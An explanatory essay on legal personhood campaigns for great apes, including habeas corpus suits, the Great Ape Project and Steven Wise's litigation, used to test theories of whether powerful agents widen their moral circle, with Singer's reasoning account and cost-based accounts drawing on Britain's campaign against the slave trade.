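# Great ape personhood campaigns and whether powerful agents widen their moral circle

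## Great apes, legal persons and the moral circle

Great ape personhood is the proposal that the law should treat chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans as rights holders rather than property. Since 1993, campaigners have put it to courts, parliaments and voters in several countries. They want apes to have the same basic protection against killing, imprisonment and torture that humans have.

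Humans hold almost all the power in their relationship with great apes. They decide whether an ape's forest stands, where a captive ape lives and whether it breeds. Apes cannot bargain, vote or retaliate. Philosophers use the term "moral circle" for the beings whose interests an agent counts for their own sake. An agent is dominant over another when it is so much more capable that it decides how the other lives. The campaigns therefore bear on the general question of whether dominant agents widen their moral circle when nothing forces them to.

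### The animals and their abilities

Chimpanzees live across equatorial Africa, bonobos only in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, gorillas in central Africa, and orangutans on Borneo and Sumatra. Campaigners often write of "nonhuman great apes" to emphasize that humans belong to the same biological family, but "great apes" alone usually excludes humans.

Most of the evidence in the lawsuits concerns chimpanzees. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation that sues on behalf of animals, gathered statements from six primatologists, including Jane Goodall, for a case about seven chimpanzees in a private Michigan zoo. Its *Plaintiff-Appellant's Application for Leave to Appeal* (2025) summarises them. Chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, which the experts take as a sign of a sense of self. They also plan ahead, as when one zoo chimpanzee calmly stashed stones to throw at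 visitors later. Each wild community has its own set of up to 20 tools, including sticks for opening termite mounds and stone hammers for cracking nuts. After a death, a group may spend hours in what the experts liken to a wake.

The lawyers group these abilities under the term "autonomy", meaning behaviour that an animal chooses rather than performs by reflex. Memory and foresight matter most to a case about confinement, because an animal that looks ahead might dread its confinement as well as feel it. The lawyers overstated their evidence on this point. In their summary of the science, they write that chimpanzees "might" feel the pain of anticipating a situation without end, but in their introduction they state as fact that captive chimpanzees do.

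Justice Elizabeth Welch, dissenting in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), called the evidence "considerable and seemingly undisputed". It was undisputed partly because the trial judge dismissed the case without a hearing five days after the Nonhuman Rights Project filed it, and the zoo took no part in the first appeal.

### Persons and things

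Legal systems in the English tradition divide the world into persons, who can hold rights, and things, which persons can own. A legal person is any entity the law treats as able to hold rights, including a company. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, distinguished natural persons, who are human beings, from artificial ones, which people create by law "for the purposes of society and government". A company can own a building, sign a contract and sue because lawmakers found it convenient to have a single holder for the rights and debts of many people, not because anyone supposes that it has feelings.

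Captive apes, by contrast, are property under the common law, the body of law that judges build up case by case. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Judge Ackerman (2025) traced this rule back centuries. A captive wild animal belongs to its captor, but the captor loses title if the animal regains its natural liberty. Under the ruling, the Nonhuman Rights Project, a corporation, counted as a "person" who may ask a court to free a prisoner, while the chimpanzees did not count as persons whom a court may free. The two findings are consistent because the judge was asking who can have an interest in personal liberty, and a corporation has no body to lock up. But they show that calling something a "person" tells us little unless we know which right is in question.

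Campaigners argue that whoever holds a right is a person for the purposes of that right. An ape could therefore be a person for the purposes of bodily liberty alone, without gaining the right to vote or hold a bank account.

The law treats animals that people own as things, but cruelty statutes still protect many of them. Such an animal, however, has no claim of its own that somebody can bring to court in its name.

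### How habeas corpus works

Habeas corpus is a court procedure that makes a jailer justify holding someone and frees the captive if the jailer cannot. It developed in medieval England, where courts used the Latin phrase to bring a prisoner before them. Ackerman described Michigan's version.

1. Someone applies to a judge. The captive need not do it. Any person may apply on the captive's behalf, which is how an organisation can try to act for an ape.
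2. The judge reads the application. Unless the captive has no entitlement to relief, the judge must promptly issue either the writ, which obliges the jailer to bring the captive to court, or an order to show cause, which obliges the jailer only to explain.
3. The jailer answers with a "return", a statement of the grounds for the detention.
4. The court decides whether those grounds are good in law. If they are, the captive goes back. If not, the captive goes free, or into suitable care.

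A chimpanzee released from a roadside zoo in Michigan would still need suitable care. The statute lets a judge place a prisoner, such as a child, in the custody of someone the court thinks proper, and the Nonhuman Rights Project asks for transfer to an accredited sanctuary.

The precedent its lawyers cite most is James Somerset's case. Slave traders captured Somerset in West Africa when he was about eight, and a merchant named Charles Stewart bought him in Virginia in 1749 and later took him to London. According to English Heritage's *The Somerset v Stewart Case*, Somerset left Stewart on 1 October 1771, and on 26 November slave hunters seized him on Stewart's orders. They delivered him to John Knowles, captain of a ship that was to carry him to Jamaica for sale. On 3 December his godparents applied for habeas corpus, and six days later Knowles produced him in court. Lord Mansfield, the chief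 justice, released him until the hearing and worked to get the parties to settle.

The Court of King's Bench report of *Somerset v. Stewart* records Knowles's return, his formal justification for detaining Somerset. It relied on the laws and opinions of Virginia and Jamaica, under which slaves were "goods and chattels". Mansfield held that "the only question before us" was whether this justification was sufficient, and on 22 June 1772 he ruled that it was not. He called slavery "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law", meaning law that a legislature or other authority has expressly laid down. He found no such law in England that allowed this detention, so Somerset went free.

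Lincoln's Inn's *Somerset's case* stresses that the ruling decided only that a master could not detain a slave in England in order to ship him back to the plantations. But many people took it to have ended slavery in England. Somerset seems to have been one of them. Within weeks, a servant ran away after telling the household about a letter in which Somerset reported that Mansfield had freed all the slaves.

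Modern campaigners draw on the procedure in the case. Mansfield issued the writ and heard argument before anyone had settled whether a slave could have a right to liberty. Campaigners argue that a judge today should likewise assume for the moment that a chimpanzee could have that right, and require the zoo to respond. Ackerman replied that enslaved people had always been persons and the law had wrongly allowed others to treat them as property, so freeing them corrected a failure to honour human personhood and did not extend personhood beyond humans. The comparison also offends many people, and New York's highest court called it "odious" in a case about an elephant.

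The law report gives some support to each side. Mansfield accepted that a contract for the sale of a slave was valid in England, which made Somerset merchandise in one respect, but he treated an inquiry into "the person of the slave himself" as a different matter. The procedural lesson seems sound as far as it goes, but the deeper analogy is weaker. Somerset won because no rule of English law authorised his detention, whereas the common law has long allowed people to own animals. A judge who freed an ape by analogy with Somerset would have to overturn that rule or make an exception to it.

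### Two campaigns

The modern movement began with a book. In 1993 Paola Cavalieri, an Italian philosopher, and Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, published *The Great Ape Project*, a collection of essays by scientists and scholars, and founded an organisation of the same name. Its central text is a Declaration on Great Apes, which demands that humans extend "the community of equals" to the other apes. The Great Ape Project's *The GAP FAQ List* (1996) reproduces the declaration's three rights:

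- Life. Nobody may kill a member of the community except in strictly defined circumstances, such as self-defence.
- Liberty. Nobody may imprison a member without due legal process. Detaining one who has committed no crime is allowable only for that individual's own good or to protect the public, and the detainee must be able to appeal to a tribunal, through an advocate if need be.
- Freedom from torture. Deliberately inflicting severe pain is wrong, whether someone does it wantonly "or for an alleged benefit to others".

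Those last words would rule out painful medical experiments, however useful. The liberty clause would empty most ape enclosures. The organisation opposed zoos but accepted sanctuaries as a stopgap for animals that could not return to the wild. On this view, equals can be treated differently. Small children belong to the community but cannot vote, and human guardians would speak for apes much as they do for children. The long-term aim was a United Nations declaration, followed by protected territories under an international trustee.

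The Great Ape Project limited its campaign to apes for tactical reasons. Animal advocates had traditionally asked for a little on behalf of all animals, but it preferred "asking everything for some", hoping that breaching the species barrier for apes would bring it down for other animals too. Its demands have since softened a little. The liberty clause in its later, shorter *World Declaration on Great Apes Rights* includes no tribunal or right to immediate release, and provides that apes already in captivity should live in spacious places with their own kind.

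Steven Wise, an American lawyer, took the idea to court. *A renowned animal rights pioneer*, by his colleagues at the Nonhuman Rights Project, traces his interest to *Animal Liberation* and his change of strategy to his ten years as president of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. He found that lawyers suing under welfare statutes had to show how an animal's treatment had harmed a human, since injury to the animal alone was not grounds for a case. In 1995 he founded the Center for the Expansion of Fundamental Rights, which became the Nonhuman Rights Project, and told the tax authorities that litigation would start within ten years.

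*Steven Wise Tribute, Part III* (Stein, Price-Wise and Choplin, 2024) describes how Wise's team compared all 50 American states, asking among other things whether a state's common law included the Somerset decision and whether a stranger could petition on a prisoner's behalf. They chose New York, and on 2 December 2013 they filed a petition on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee who lived alone in a cage in a shed on a used-trailer lot. Wise chose his first clients from species whose autonomy he thought science had proved, namely great apes, elephants, and whales and dolphins. He treated autonomy as sufficient for a right to liberty but did not claim it was necessary.

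Cavalieri and Singer wanted three rights for every ape at once. Wise, who died in 2024, instead asked judges, who could act without waiting for a legislature, to grant one right to one or a few named animals at a time. His group has yet to win in any state's highest court, according to Michigan Public's *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo* (2026). Its elephant case was before Hawaiʻi's Supreme Court in November, according to Angarone's *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (2026).

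### Concern, protection and legal right

People who disagree about whether the campaigns have succeeded are often counting different things.

Concern is the attitude that a being's interests matter, and it need not change any rule or behaviour. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Rights Group to Michigan's Highest Court* (2025) reports a poll in which 61% of Michigan residents said they would support recognising chimpanzees as legal persons, given that corporations are. The group commissioned the poll, and mentioning corporations in the question encourages agreement. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures only stated support, and the seven chimpanzees remained in the same place.

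Protection is a rule, enforced by officials, that limits what people may do to a being. By 2008, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had both acted to protect great apes from harmful experiments. No ape is a party to such a rule, so nobody can object in the ape's name if officials neglect it or a later government repeals it.

A legal right is a claim that the law recognises as belonging to the being itself, and that someone may enforce on its behalf. The usual example comes from Argentina, where the authorities recognised an orangutan and a chimpanzee as "non-human people" and ordered them moved out of cramped enclosures, according to AFP's *Spain seeks ground-breaking law for great apes* (2024).

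Spain's experience shows how easily rights and moral concern can be confused. In June 2008 a parliamentary committee declared its support for the Great Ape Project, and *The Rights of Apes and Humans* (Project Syndicate, 2008) hailed the vote as historic. The vote was about rights, but AFP reports that members of parliament never followed it up, so Spain's apes gained concern from it rather than rights.

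Other legal protections can do more good than a right. A ban on experiments covers every laboratory in a country, while a court order enforcing a right may move a single chimpanzee to a better enclosure. The advantage of a right is that advocates can still enforce it when officials lose interest.

### The question and four answers to it

Evidence could at least partly settle whether powerful agents reliably come to consider the interests of weaker beings they could ignore, and whether considering those interests changes how the agents act.

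"Reliably" means that the pattern has to recur across countries and decades, so one sympathetic judge is not enough. Motive matters as well. A laboratory that stops using chimpanzees because it has found a cheaper method has not shown that anybody considered the chimpanzees' interests. The best evidence comes from cases where people considered apes' interests even though it meant giving something up. No choice of cases gets around the fact that humans are not a single agent. All the pressure on courts and parliaments has come from other humans, so the record is evidence of whether part of a dominant group takes up the cause of outsiders and whether the rest go along.

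The two sides hold opposite views of what power implies. The Great Ape Project argues that responsibility comes from having both power and the ability to choose, so humans owe apes fair treatment because apes are helpless. Ackerman quoted the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that there can be no covenant with beasts because they cannot understand or accept its terms.

There are four competing interpretations of the record. Singer, whose book *The Expanding Circle* Justice Welch cited in the Michigan dissent, holds that reasoning itself widens the moral circle, because people who must defend their conduct on impartial grounds find it hard to consider only their own group. A more sceptical interpretation is that the powerful extend consideration when it requires little sacrifice and hold back when it requires more. Those who think rights belong only to humans see no shortfall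 to explain, since on their view people can owe apes decent treatment without owing them rights. Some critics hold that apes win favour because they resemble humans. If so, the campaigns have extended the circle to the animals most like humans and left most others outside it.

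## The view that reasoning widens the circle

The historian W. E. H. Lecky gave the idea its modern form in 1869. He conceded that people in different ages have approved of different acts, including infanticide and gladiatorial combat, but he argued that their standards tend to move in the same direction. Benevolence at first covers only the family, and then "the circle expanding includes first a class, then a nation", then all humanity, until it affects how people treat animals. He thought people know by intuition that benevolence is better than malevolence. He also thought that growing knowledge changes morals mostly by changing how people live.

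Singer (1981) opened *The Expanding Circle* with a quotation from Lecky but gave reasoning a much larger role than Lecky did. He set out to explain how an animal that evolved to favour its relatives could come to care about strangers, and eventually about other species.

### From kin to other species

Singer starts with behaviour that does not require ethics. Natural selection favours parents that feed and defend their young, because the young share their genes. It can also favour exchanges of help between unrelated animals, if they live together long enough to return the help and turn against cheats. Early humans inherited both tendencies, and neither extends to strangers who can give nothing back.

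Language allowed people in a quarrel to ask each other for reasons. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without explaining the difference. In Singer's example, a woman takes nuts that another member of her tribe has gathered, but forbids anyone to take hers. The others can ask why the two cases differ, and "because it benefits me" will not persuade them. She needs a reason that the whole group could accept. A warrior might claim a bigger share because he fights well. This reason is self-serving, but it commits him to allowing the same share to anyone who fights as well, and to accepting less if his own skill fades.

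The same demand then applies to how the group treats outsiders. Someone who has accepted that "it benefits me" does not justify taking a neighbour's nuts will find it hard to explain why "it benefits my tribe" justifies taking another tribe's. Singer thinks that reasoning beings cannot comfortably hold both positions, and that consistency requires giving equal weight to the similar interests of everyone affected. He compares the process to an escalator. The people who first gave each other reasons did not know where that would lead, just as those who cut notches in sticks to keep count did not know they had started towards square roots.

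Singer argues that reasoning leads people beyond their own species, because "he is one of us" is no better a reason when "us" means humans than when it means a smaller group. He draws the limit at sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. Imagining oneself in the place of a felled tree "yields a perfect blank", so there is nothing to weigh. He counts a mouse's pain as much as similar pain in a human, but he does not ask for identical treatment, since a mouse has no interest in education.

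Singer applied the claim to all "rational, social beings". He wrote that even in a remote galaxy, their standards should tend towards impartiality, though other forces might hold this tendency back more or less strongly than on Earth.

The most contestable step in the book is from giving acceptable reasons to counting everyone's interests equally. The warrior's rule can be stated impartially and still favour warriors. Singer replies that anyone who defends such a rule must say either that it is good for everybody, in which case the defence rests on equal consideration, or that it is right whatever its effects. He rejected the second defence because he could not see how moral truths could exist independently of anybody's interests. In his preface to the 2011 edition he writes that he would now be more open to objective truth in ethics, which makes some of the rival views he had ruled out possible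 again.

Animals present a further difficulty because an ape, unlike a neighbouring tribe, cannot demand reasons for how it is treated. The pressure has to come from people who notice their own inconsistency and dislike it, or from others who keep pointing it out. Singer admits that the dislike is often weak. People can get rid of it by adopting a convenient belief or losing interest in the subject, and plenty of swindlers reason brilliantly. His claim is therefore about what groups do over long periods. His clearest evidence that people help strangers at all is Britain's blood service, to which more than a million people a year gave blood, unpaid, for patients they would never meet, although 94% of people did not give.

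Edward Westermarck, writing earlier in the twentieth century, offered a rival explanation, that the circle widened because sympathy spread as communities grew from villages into nations. Singer accepts that this happened too, and adds that groups which trade have reason to treat each other fairly. Among humans, the effects of argument are hard to separate from those of trade, because people tend to start reasoning with their neighbours at about the time they start trading with them. The treatment of apes is a cleaner test, because treating them well doesn't gain anyone a trading partner.

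### Why apes came next

Singer's principle gives apes no special status, since it also covers mice. Campaigners began with apes partly because a sharp line between humans and apes is harder to defend than one between humans and any other animal.

In February 2018, seventeen philosophers made that case to New York's highest court on behalf of Tommy and another captive chimpanzee, Kiko. Andrews, Comstock and colleagues (2018) note in *Proposed Brief by Amici Curiae Philosophers in Support of the Petitioner-Appellant* that humans and chimpanzees are about as closely related as African and Indian elephants. Some theorists would move chimpanzees and bonobos into the human genus, *Homo*. Carl Linnaeus, who devised the basic system of biological classification in the eighteenth century, told a colleague that he had given humans a separate genus more to placate theologians than for scientific reasons.

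In Singer's argument, shared ancestry matters only because related animals are likely to have similar abilities. Primatologists told the New York courts that chimpanzees have favourite tools, prefer certain companions and will refuse a small reward to wait for a larger one. An animal with preferences and plans plausibly has more to lose from captivity than one without them.

Steven Wise turned this idea into a legal criterion he called practical autonomy. A being has it if it can want things, act intentionally to get them, and understand, even dimly, that it is the one wanting and trying. He deliberately chose a low standard. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who tied personhood to autonomy, understood autonomy as something like the ability to examine principles of action in the abstract. Andrews and colleagues object that few adults do this before they act and young children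 cannot, so Kant's standard would exclude many humans. They prefer a definition by the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp and the psychologist Victoria Wobber, under which an individual acts autonomously when it starts an action intentionally, with adequate information and free of controlling influences.

Wise and Singer were answering different questions. Singer wanted to know whose interests count, and he thinks being able to feel is enough. Wise wanted a sufficient condition for a right to liberty that a judge could accept without deciding whether mice have that right too.

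### The argument from species overlap

An opponent may say that even a clever ape falls well short of a normal adult human. The usual response is the argument from species overlap, which philosophers often call the argument from marginal cases. The full argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Like cases deserve like treatment, so a difference in basic rights requires a relevant difference between the beings.
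2. Every human has a basic right to liberty, including babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities.
3. No mental ability belongs to every human and to no animal.
4. Belonging to a particular species is not in itself a relevant difference.
5. No relevant relationship, such as membership of a community, includes every human and excludes every animal.
6. Therefore nothing justifies giving the right to every human and to no animal.

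Almost everyone accepts that like cases deserve like treatment, but this principle requires only consistency. A tyrant who denied liberty to babies and apes alike would satisfy it. The principle supports a right to liberty for apes only if we refuse to take that right from any human. Most people do refuse, and so do Andrews and colleagues, who keep every human who now counts as a person and ask who else then qualifies.

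The premise about mental abilities is factual and well supported. The philosophers consider the usual candidates, including language, rationality, self-awareness and reciprocity. A newborn has none of these in developed form, while an adult chimpanzee has at least some of them. Sentience would include newborns, but also mice. Perhaps the best reply is that a baby will normally grow into a reasoner and a chimpanzee will not. This reply covers most babies, but not a person whose cognitive disability is permanent.

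Andrews and colleagues use biology to argue against limiting personhood to the human species. Species change gradually, their members vary, and no set of essential traits defines them. *Homo sapiens* is also one level in a nested classification, so a judge who draws the line there needs a reason not to draw it at the family, which includes the great apes. This argument is weaker than they suppose, because a boundary that was vague millions of years ago can be sharp today, and no judge has trouble telling a chimpanzee from a human. Their better point is that people who defend the species line usually end up citing something humans typically have, such as reason, which makes that ability the criterion instead of species. An opponent can still hold that rights belong to kinds of being, whatever the abilities of each member, and the overlap in abilities between humans and other apes does not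 refute that position.

The premise about relationships is the weakest. A New York appeals court that ruled against the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko in 2017 held that infants and comatose patients have rights because they belong to the human community. (Others say that rights come from a social contract, which apes cannot join.) Andrews and colleagues answer that people have already brought Tommy and Kiko into that community by making them depend on keepers for food, water and shelter. But that would seem to include every dog and most farm animals, and to exclude a wild chimpanzee who doesn't depend on people. They also offer a narrower definition that requires members to have beliefs, emotions and a capacity for autonomy as well, but this brings back the question of who has which abilities.

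So the argument works against anyone who bases human rights on mental ability, but much less well against those who base them on kinship or kind. The New York Court of Appeals accepted the brief in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. ex rel. Tommy v. Lavery* (2018) on 8 May, and according to Choplin in *Chimpanzee Rights*, one of its judges referred to it favourably in an opinion that month.

### What should happen if Singer is right

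If reasoning widens the circle, new evidence about apes' minds or new arguments should change how people treat apes, and the change should come sooner where debate is open. Singer draws here on Gunnar Myrdal, the Swedish economist who published a study of American racism in 1944. Myrdal observed that public argument kept bringing white Americans' prejudices into conflict with the principles they professed for all human beings.

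Some of the changes should also require sacrifices from the people who make them, since the case for including apes is no weaker when apes are useful. In Singer's account, reasons compete with desires, so large sacrifices should slow change but not always prevent it. Britain's ban on the slave trade in 1807 is a precedent. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, cite historical research showing that the trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament banned it, and conclude that moral campaigning did more than economics to end it.

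Reversals should be rare, because once somebody has exposed a bad reason, later generations can use the same criticism. But they can still happen. France, for example, used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died owning land or goods there. The National Assembly abolished the rule in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood. The Napoleonic Code then limited the exemption to foreigners whose own countries gave French citizens the same treatment, and France dropped that condition in 1819.

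This theory makes so many allowances that it risks explaining any outcome. Its defenders can credit reason if apes gain protection and blame strong desires if they don't. The strongest evidence against it would be a long run of cases in which people accept the facts but make only changes that require little sacrifice. The treatment of farm animals seems to be such a case. Anthis and Paez report that about 87% of American adults believe farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, yet the share who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at around 5–6% since 1999.

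### Beings that fell out of the circle

The widening may be partly an illusion. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the online essayist Gwern Branwen lists beings that people once took seriously and now ignore. The ancient Greeks told of the god Pan complaining to a messenger that the city had neglected his sacrifices; the legislature listened respectfully to the messenger's report and put matters right. Families made offerings to their ancestors and held land partly on their behalf, whereas many people today cannot name their great-grandparents. People in earlier modern times ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint. Snakes were once among the most common sacred animals, and medieval courts tried rats and insects and sometimes acquitted them.

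Gwern argues that believers in moral progress count the groups their society has learned to include, but rule out by definition those it has come to ignore. A pious Athenian might see the last two thousand years as a moral collapse.

The obvious reply is that people stopped honouring Pan because they stopped believing in him, not because they stopped caring about him. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who makes the same point about witches by saying that a man isn't humane for giving up mousetraps if he thinks there are no mice in the house.

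This accounts for the loss of most gods from the circle and, for anyone who thinks the dead experience nothing, most ancestors. But it applies to additions too. If people abandoned witch trials because they knew more rather than because they were kinder, perhaps the same is true when they protect chimpanzees after learning that chimpanzees plan ahead. Singer can accept this, since he expects people to respond to evidence. But it means the ape campaigns could succeed without anyone becoming more generous.

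Gwern also points out that many believers neglect the beings they profess to believe in. In Iceland, builders may pause a project so that elves can move out, but the project goes ahead. Some of the excluded beings plainly exist, such as sacred snakes and prisoners. People may have protected the snakes for a god's sake, in which case the snakes' own interests never counted. Gwern quotes an estimate that at least 50,000 American men wake up in solitary confinement each day.

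Loss of belief explains factory farming least of all. Anthis and Paez distinguish the moral circle that people report from the one their choices imply. The reported circle seems to be expanding in some societies to include animals, but the implied circle, they argue, has clearly narrowed once we count the more than 100 billion animals on factory farms. One could object that farm animals were never far inside the circle, and that an old indifference now affects more of them. Still, this gap between reports and choices is a good reason to judge the ape campaigns by what people do rather than by opinion polls.

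### Whether concern spreads

Anthis and Paez do not regard a wider circle as inevitable, but they want people to work for it. They claim that concern for one excluded group makes concern for others easier. Their examples include William Wilberforce, who campaigned against slavery and helped to found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued for abolition, women's equality and the moral consideration of animals. They also cite psychological studies in which people who rank humans far above animals tend to show more racial prejudice.

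This is better evidence of a link than of a cause. Wilberforce may have had wide sympathies to begin with, and people who dislike hierarchy probably dislike it everywhere. Neither example shows that a victory for one group makes indifferent people care about the next. Anthis and Paez themselves expect uneven progress, and doubt that even primates will all be included at once. The Great Ape Project started with apes on the bet that concern would spread to other animals. If it does not, a right for chimpanzees would help only chimpanzees.

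## The view that the circle widens when it costs the powerful little

By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery immoral, but until the early 1780s hardly anyone campaigned to end it in the colonies. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape trace this early disapproval to the belief that all men have a right to liberty. This belief is the kind of impartial reason that Singer thinks widens the circle, but it changed very little for decades.

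People who doubt the power of argument explain such delays by the interests of the powerful. They argue that someone can nearly always make a good case for including an excluded group, but the powerful act on it only once they would lose little by doing so. If they are right, campaigns for apes should succeed where humans have little use for apes or their land, and fail elsewhere.

### Inclusion as a luxury

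The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), give the fullest account of why wide moral circles appear in some conditions and not others. They begin with water fleas, some species of which grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so it is worth growing only when predators are around.

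Buchanan and Powell think human hostility to outsiders works in a similar way. People can develop either a narrow morality or a wide one, depending on the signs of danger around them as they grow up. These signs include violence, infectious disease and competition for scarce resources, which went with trouble from other groups in the distant past. But a group that fights every stranger loses allies, trading partners and spouses, so evolution would have favoured people who could relax when the danger was low. Buchanan and Powell first compare the mechanism to a switch, then suggest that a dial is closer because a morality can be more or less inclusive.

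Humans also learn from each other whom to fear, so a false belief in a threat can narrow the moral circle as much as a real threat can. Leaders who gain from such a belief have a reason to spread it.

Buchanan and Powell cite evidence that societies with more infectious disease tend to be more suspicious of outsiders. They also cite experiments in which one person offers a stranger a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets tend to make fairer offers. Finally, they compare chimpanzees, which compete for scattered food and often kill their neighbours, with bonobos, which have plenty of food and live fairly peacefully alongside other groups. This is an evolved difference between two species, so it is better evidence for a link between scarcity and hostility than for a flexible response. None of this evidence is about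 how people treat animals.

Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", because it is likely to spread and last only where people are physically secure and produce more than they need. People with a surplus give up less when they share with outsiders. But wealth alone is not enough. Late eighteenth-century Britain was richer and safer than before, and it also had high literacy, a busy press and a government that responded to public opinion. The gains can shrink if harsh conditions return or if many people believe they have. Buchanan and Powell doubt that the recent trend towards inclusion is inevitable or even probable.

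Economists call something a luxury if people buy more of it as they get richer. So Buchanan and Powell are mainly describing what people can afford, not what a particular reform costs. A rich country may refuse to give up a profitable industry, and a poor one may readily ban something that nobody there does.

In *Butchering Benevolence*, Sauer (2019) objects that this account concedes too much to pessimists. Discrimination and violence are worst in poor and unstable societies, so if inclusion needs wealth and security, it will fail where people need it most. He would rather build institutions that make people behave well whether or not their sympathies widen. The objection matters for wild apes, which live mostly in countries much poorer than those where the campaigns began. Paying rangers there might protect gorillas, for example, whatever the rangers feel about them.

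### What they hold about animals

Animals are central to Buchanan and Powell's case against explaining all morality by self-interest. Early human groups that refused to exploit animals would have gone without meat, skins and labour. Yet many people now believe that cruelty wrongs the animal itself, and governments spend money enforcing laws against it. Buchanan and Powell's examples include bans on great ape research, which they say reflect the high moral status people attribute to apes. They find progress for animals especially encouraging because the pressure for it came from outside the oppressed group.

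The philosopher Philip Kitcher, who explains moral progress largely as the growth of cooperation, suggests that domestication brought animals into an expanded cooperative society. Buchanan and Powell reply that exploiting animals without restraint still benefits people, so the benefits of cooperation cannot explain why people limit that exploitation. Kitcher's suggestion also would not cover wild orangutans, which are not domesticated.

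However, people who gain nothing from a ban may also give up little for it. A legislature may ban ape experiments out of sincere concern when no laboratory in the country wants to do any. The bans that Buchanan and Powell cite are evidence against the cost explanation only if somebody lost something because of them.

### Three versions of the claim

In its strongest form, this view holds that whether the powerful widen their moral circle depends only on how much they would lose by it, and that arguments don't change the outcome. The closest historical model is Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), which argued that slavery helped Britain to industrialise and then became inappropriate in a world of free trade. In Walvin and Radburn's *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’*, a discussion among four historians, James Walvin writes that a general consensus has formed around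 economic explanations, but that Williams overlooked deep changes in British culture. Kaufmann and Pape consider the claim that the sugar islands were already in decline discredited, and note that sugar production reached a new high in 1805.

A more moderate version is that moral arguments determine which changes the powerful make, and how much they would lose determines when they make them. Defenders of the slave trade had long maintained that merchant shipping to the West Indies supplied the navy with trained sailors. Petley (2015) describes how the Haitian Revolution, the victory at Trafalgar and the abolitionists' revised arguments had weakened that defence by 1807. Trafalgar made abolition look safer, but it gave nobody a reason to want it. Buchanan and Powell's view is closest to this version, since they think security allows moral arguments to have an influence but doesn't replace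 them.

On the third version, how much the powerful would have to give up determines only whether their concern turns into binding rights. They can express sympathy and make declarations while giving up little, but others can enforce a legal right against them even when it becomes inconvenient. This would explain why eighteenth-century Britons could disapprove of slavery and still buy slave-grown sugar.

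### Britain's war on the slave trade

Britain stood to lose a great deal from ending slavery. Its ships carried 52% of the people transported across the Atlantic as slaves between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Sugar from the British West Indies was worth about 4% of Britain's national income. Parliament nevertheless banned the slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in Britain's colonies, with £20 million in compensation for their owners.

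Britain then spent decades trying to make other countries stop trading slaves. It used payments and pressure to get treaties that let its navy search foreign ships. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), naval patrols captured some 1,600 ships carrying about 150,000 captives. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there. Cuba, the last big importer of slaves, banned further imports in 1867.

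Kaufmann and Pape estimated what this cost Britain from 1808 to 1867 by adding up eight kinds of loss, each as a yearly average.

| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| The slave trade, including supplies sold to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
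| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |

They give the total as 1.78%, although the eight entries add up to 1.95%. For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23% of national product between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and quarrels over searching ships damaged relations with France and the United States. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15%.

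The public knew roughly what it was paying. In 1789, a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. Officials projected that the 1833 compensation would require a 4% rise in taxes for ten years. Duties that protected sugar grown by free labour in British colonies cost consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846.

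The historian Alan Lester objects that supporters of a proposed naval memorial present the figure of roughly 2% of national income as the cost of the patrols, when the patrols, diplomacy and legal work together account for only 0.05%. Most of the rest is income that Britons might have earned if the trade and slavery had continued. Lester is right about the patrols, but forgone income still counts as a sacrifice, just as it would for a company that left an ape's forest standing. Nobody can measure that income directly, so Kaufmann and Pape had to estimate how British trade would have developed over sixty years if Parliament had done nothing. It is also doubtful that the compensation should be included, because many planters lived in England, so much of the money passed from some Britons to others.

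Other comparisons make the sacrifice look smaller. The Institute of Economic Affairs (2024) says the slave trade was no more important to the British economy than brewing or sheep farming, though this leaves out the much larger business of slave-grown sugar. Lester cites calculations by David Eltis, a historian of slavery, that Britain spent almost as much on suppression between 1816 and 1862 as it had made from the trade over the same number of years before 1807. Because the economy had grown in between, the spending was a smaller share of it than the profits had been.

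Eltis also found that the patrols used about 15% of Britain's commissioned warships at their peak in the mid-1840s, but usually far less. He found too that the navy cut them back when it needed ships for the Opium War and the Crimean War. Scholars also disagree about how much the patrols achieved. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) gives Brazil's own politics a large part in ending its slave trade. This disagreement is more about how well Britain spent its money than about how much it was willing to spend.

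Kaufmann and Pape attribute this willingness to religion and party politics. The core of the movement came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. Many of them feared that God would punish the nation for slavery, and saw slavery as part of the same corruption that oppressed them at home. After the electoral reform of 1832, they made up about 21% of voters, often enough to decide which party governed. Politicians who cared less about slavery found it safer to go along with them. In 1841 a government fell after it proposed to end the duties that kept out slave-grown sugar.

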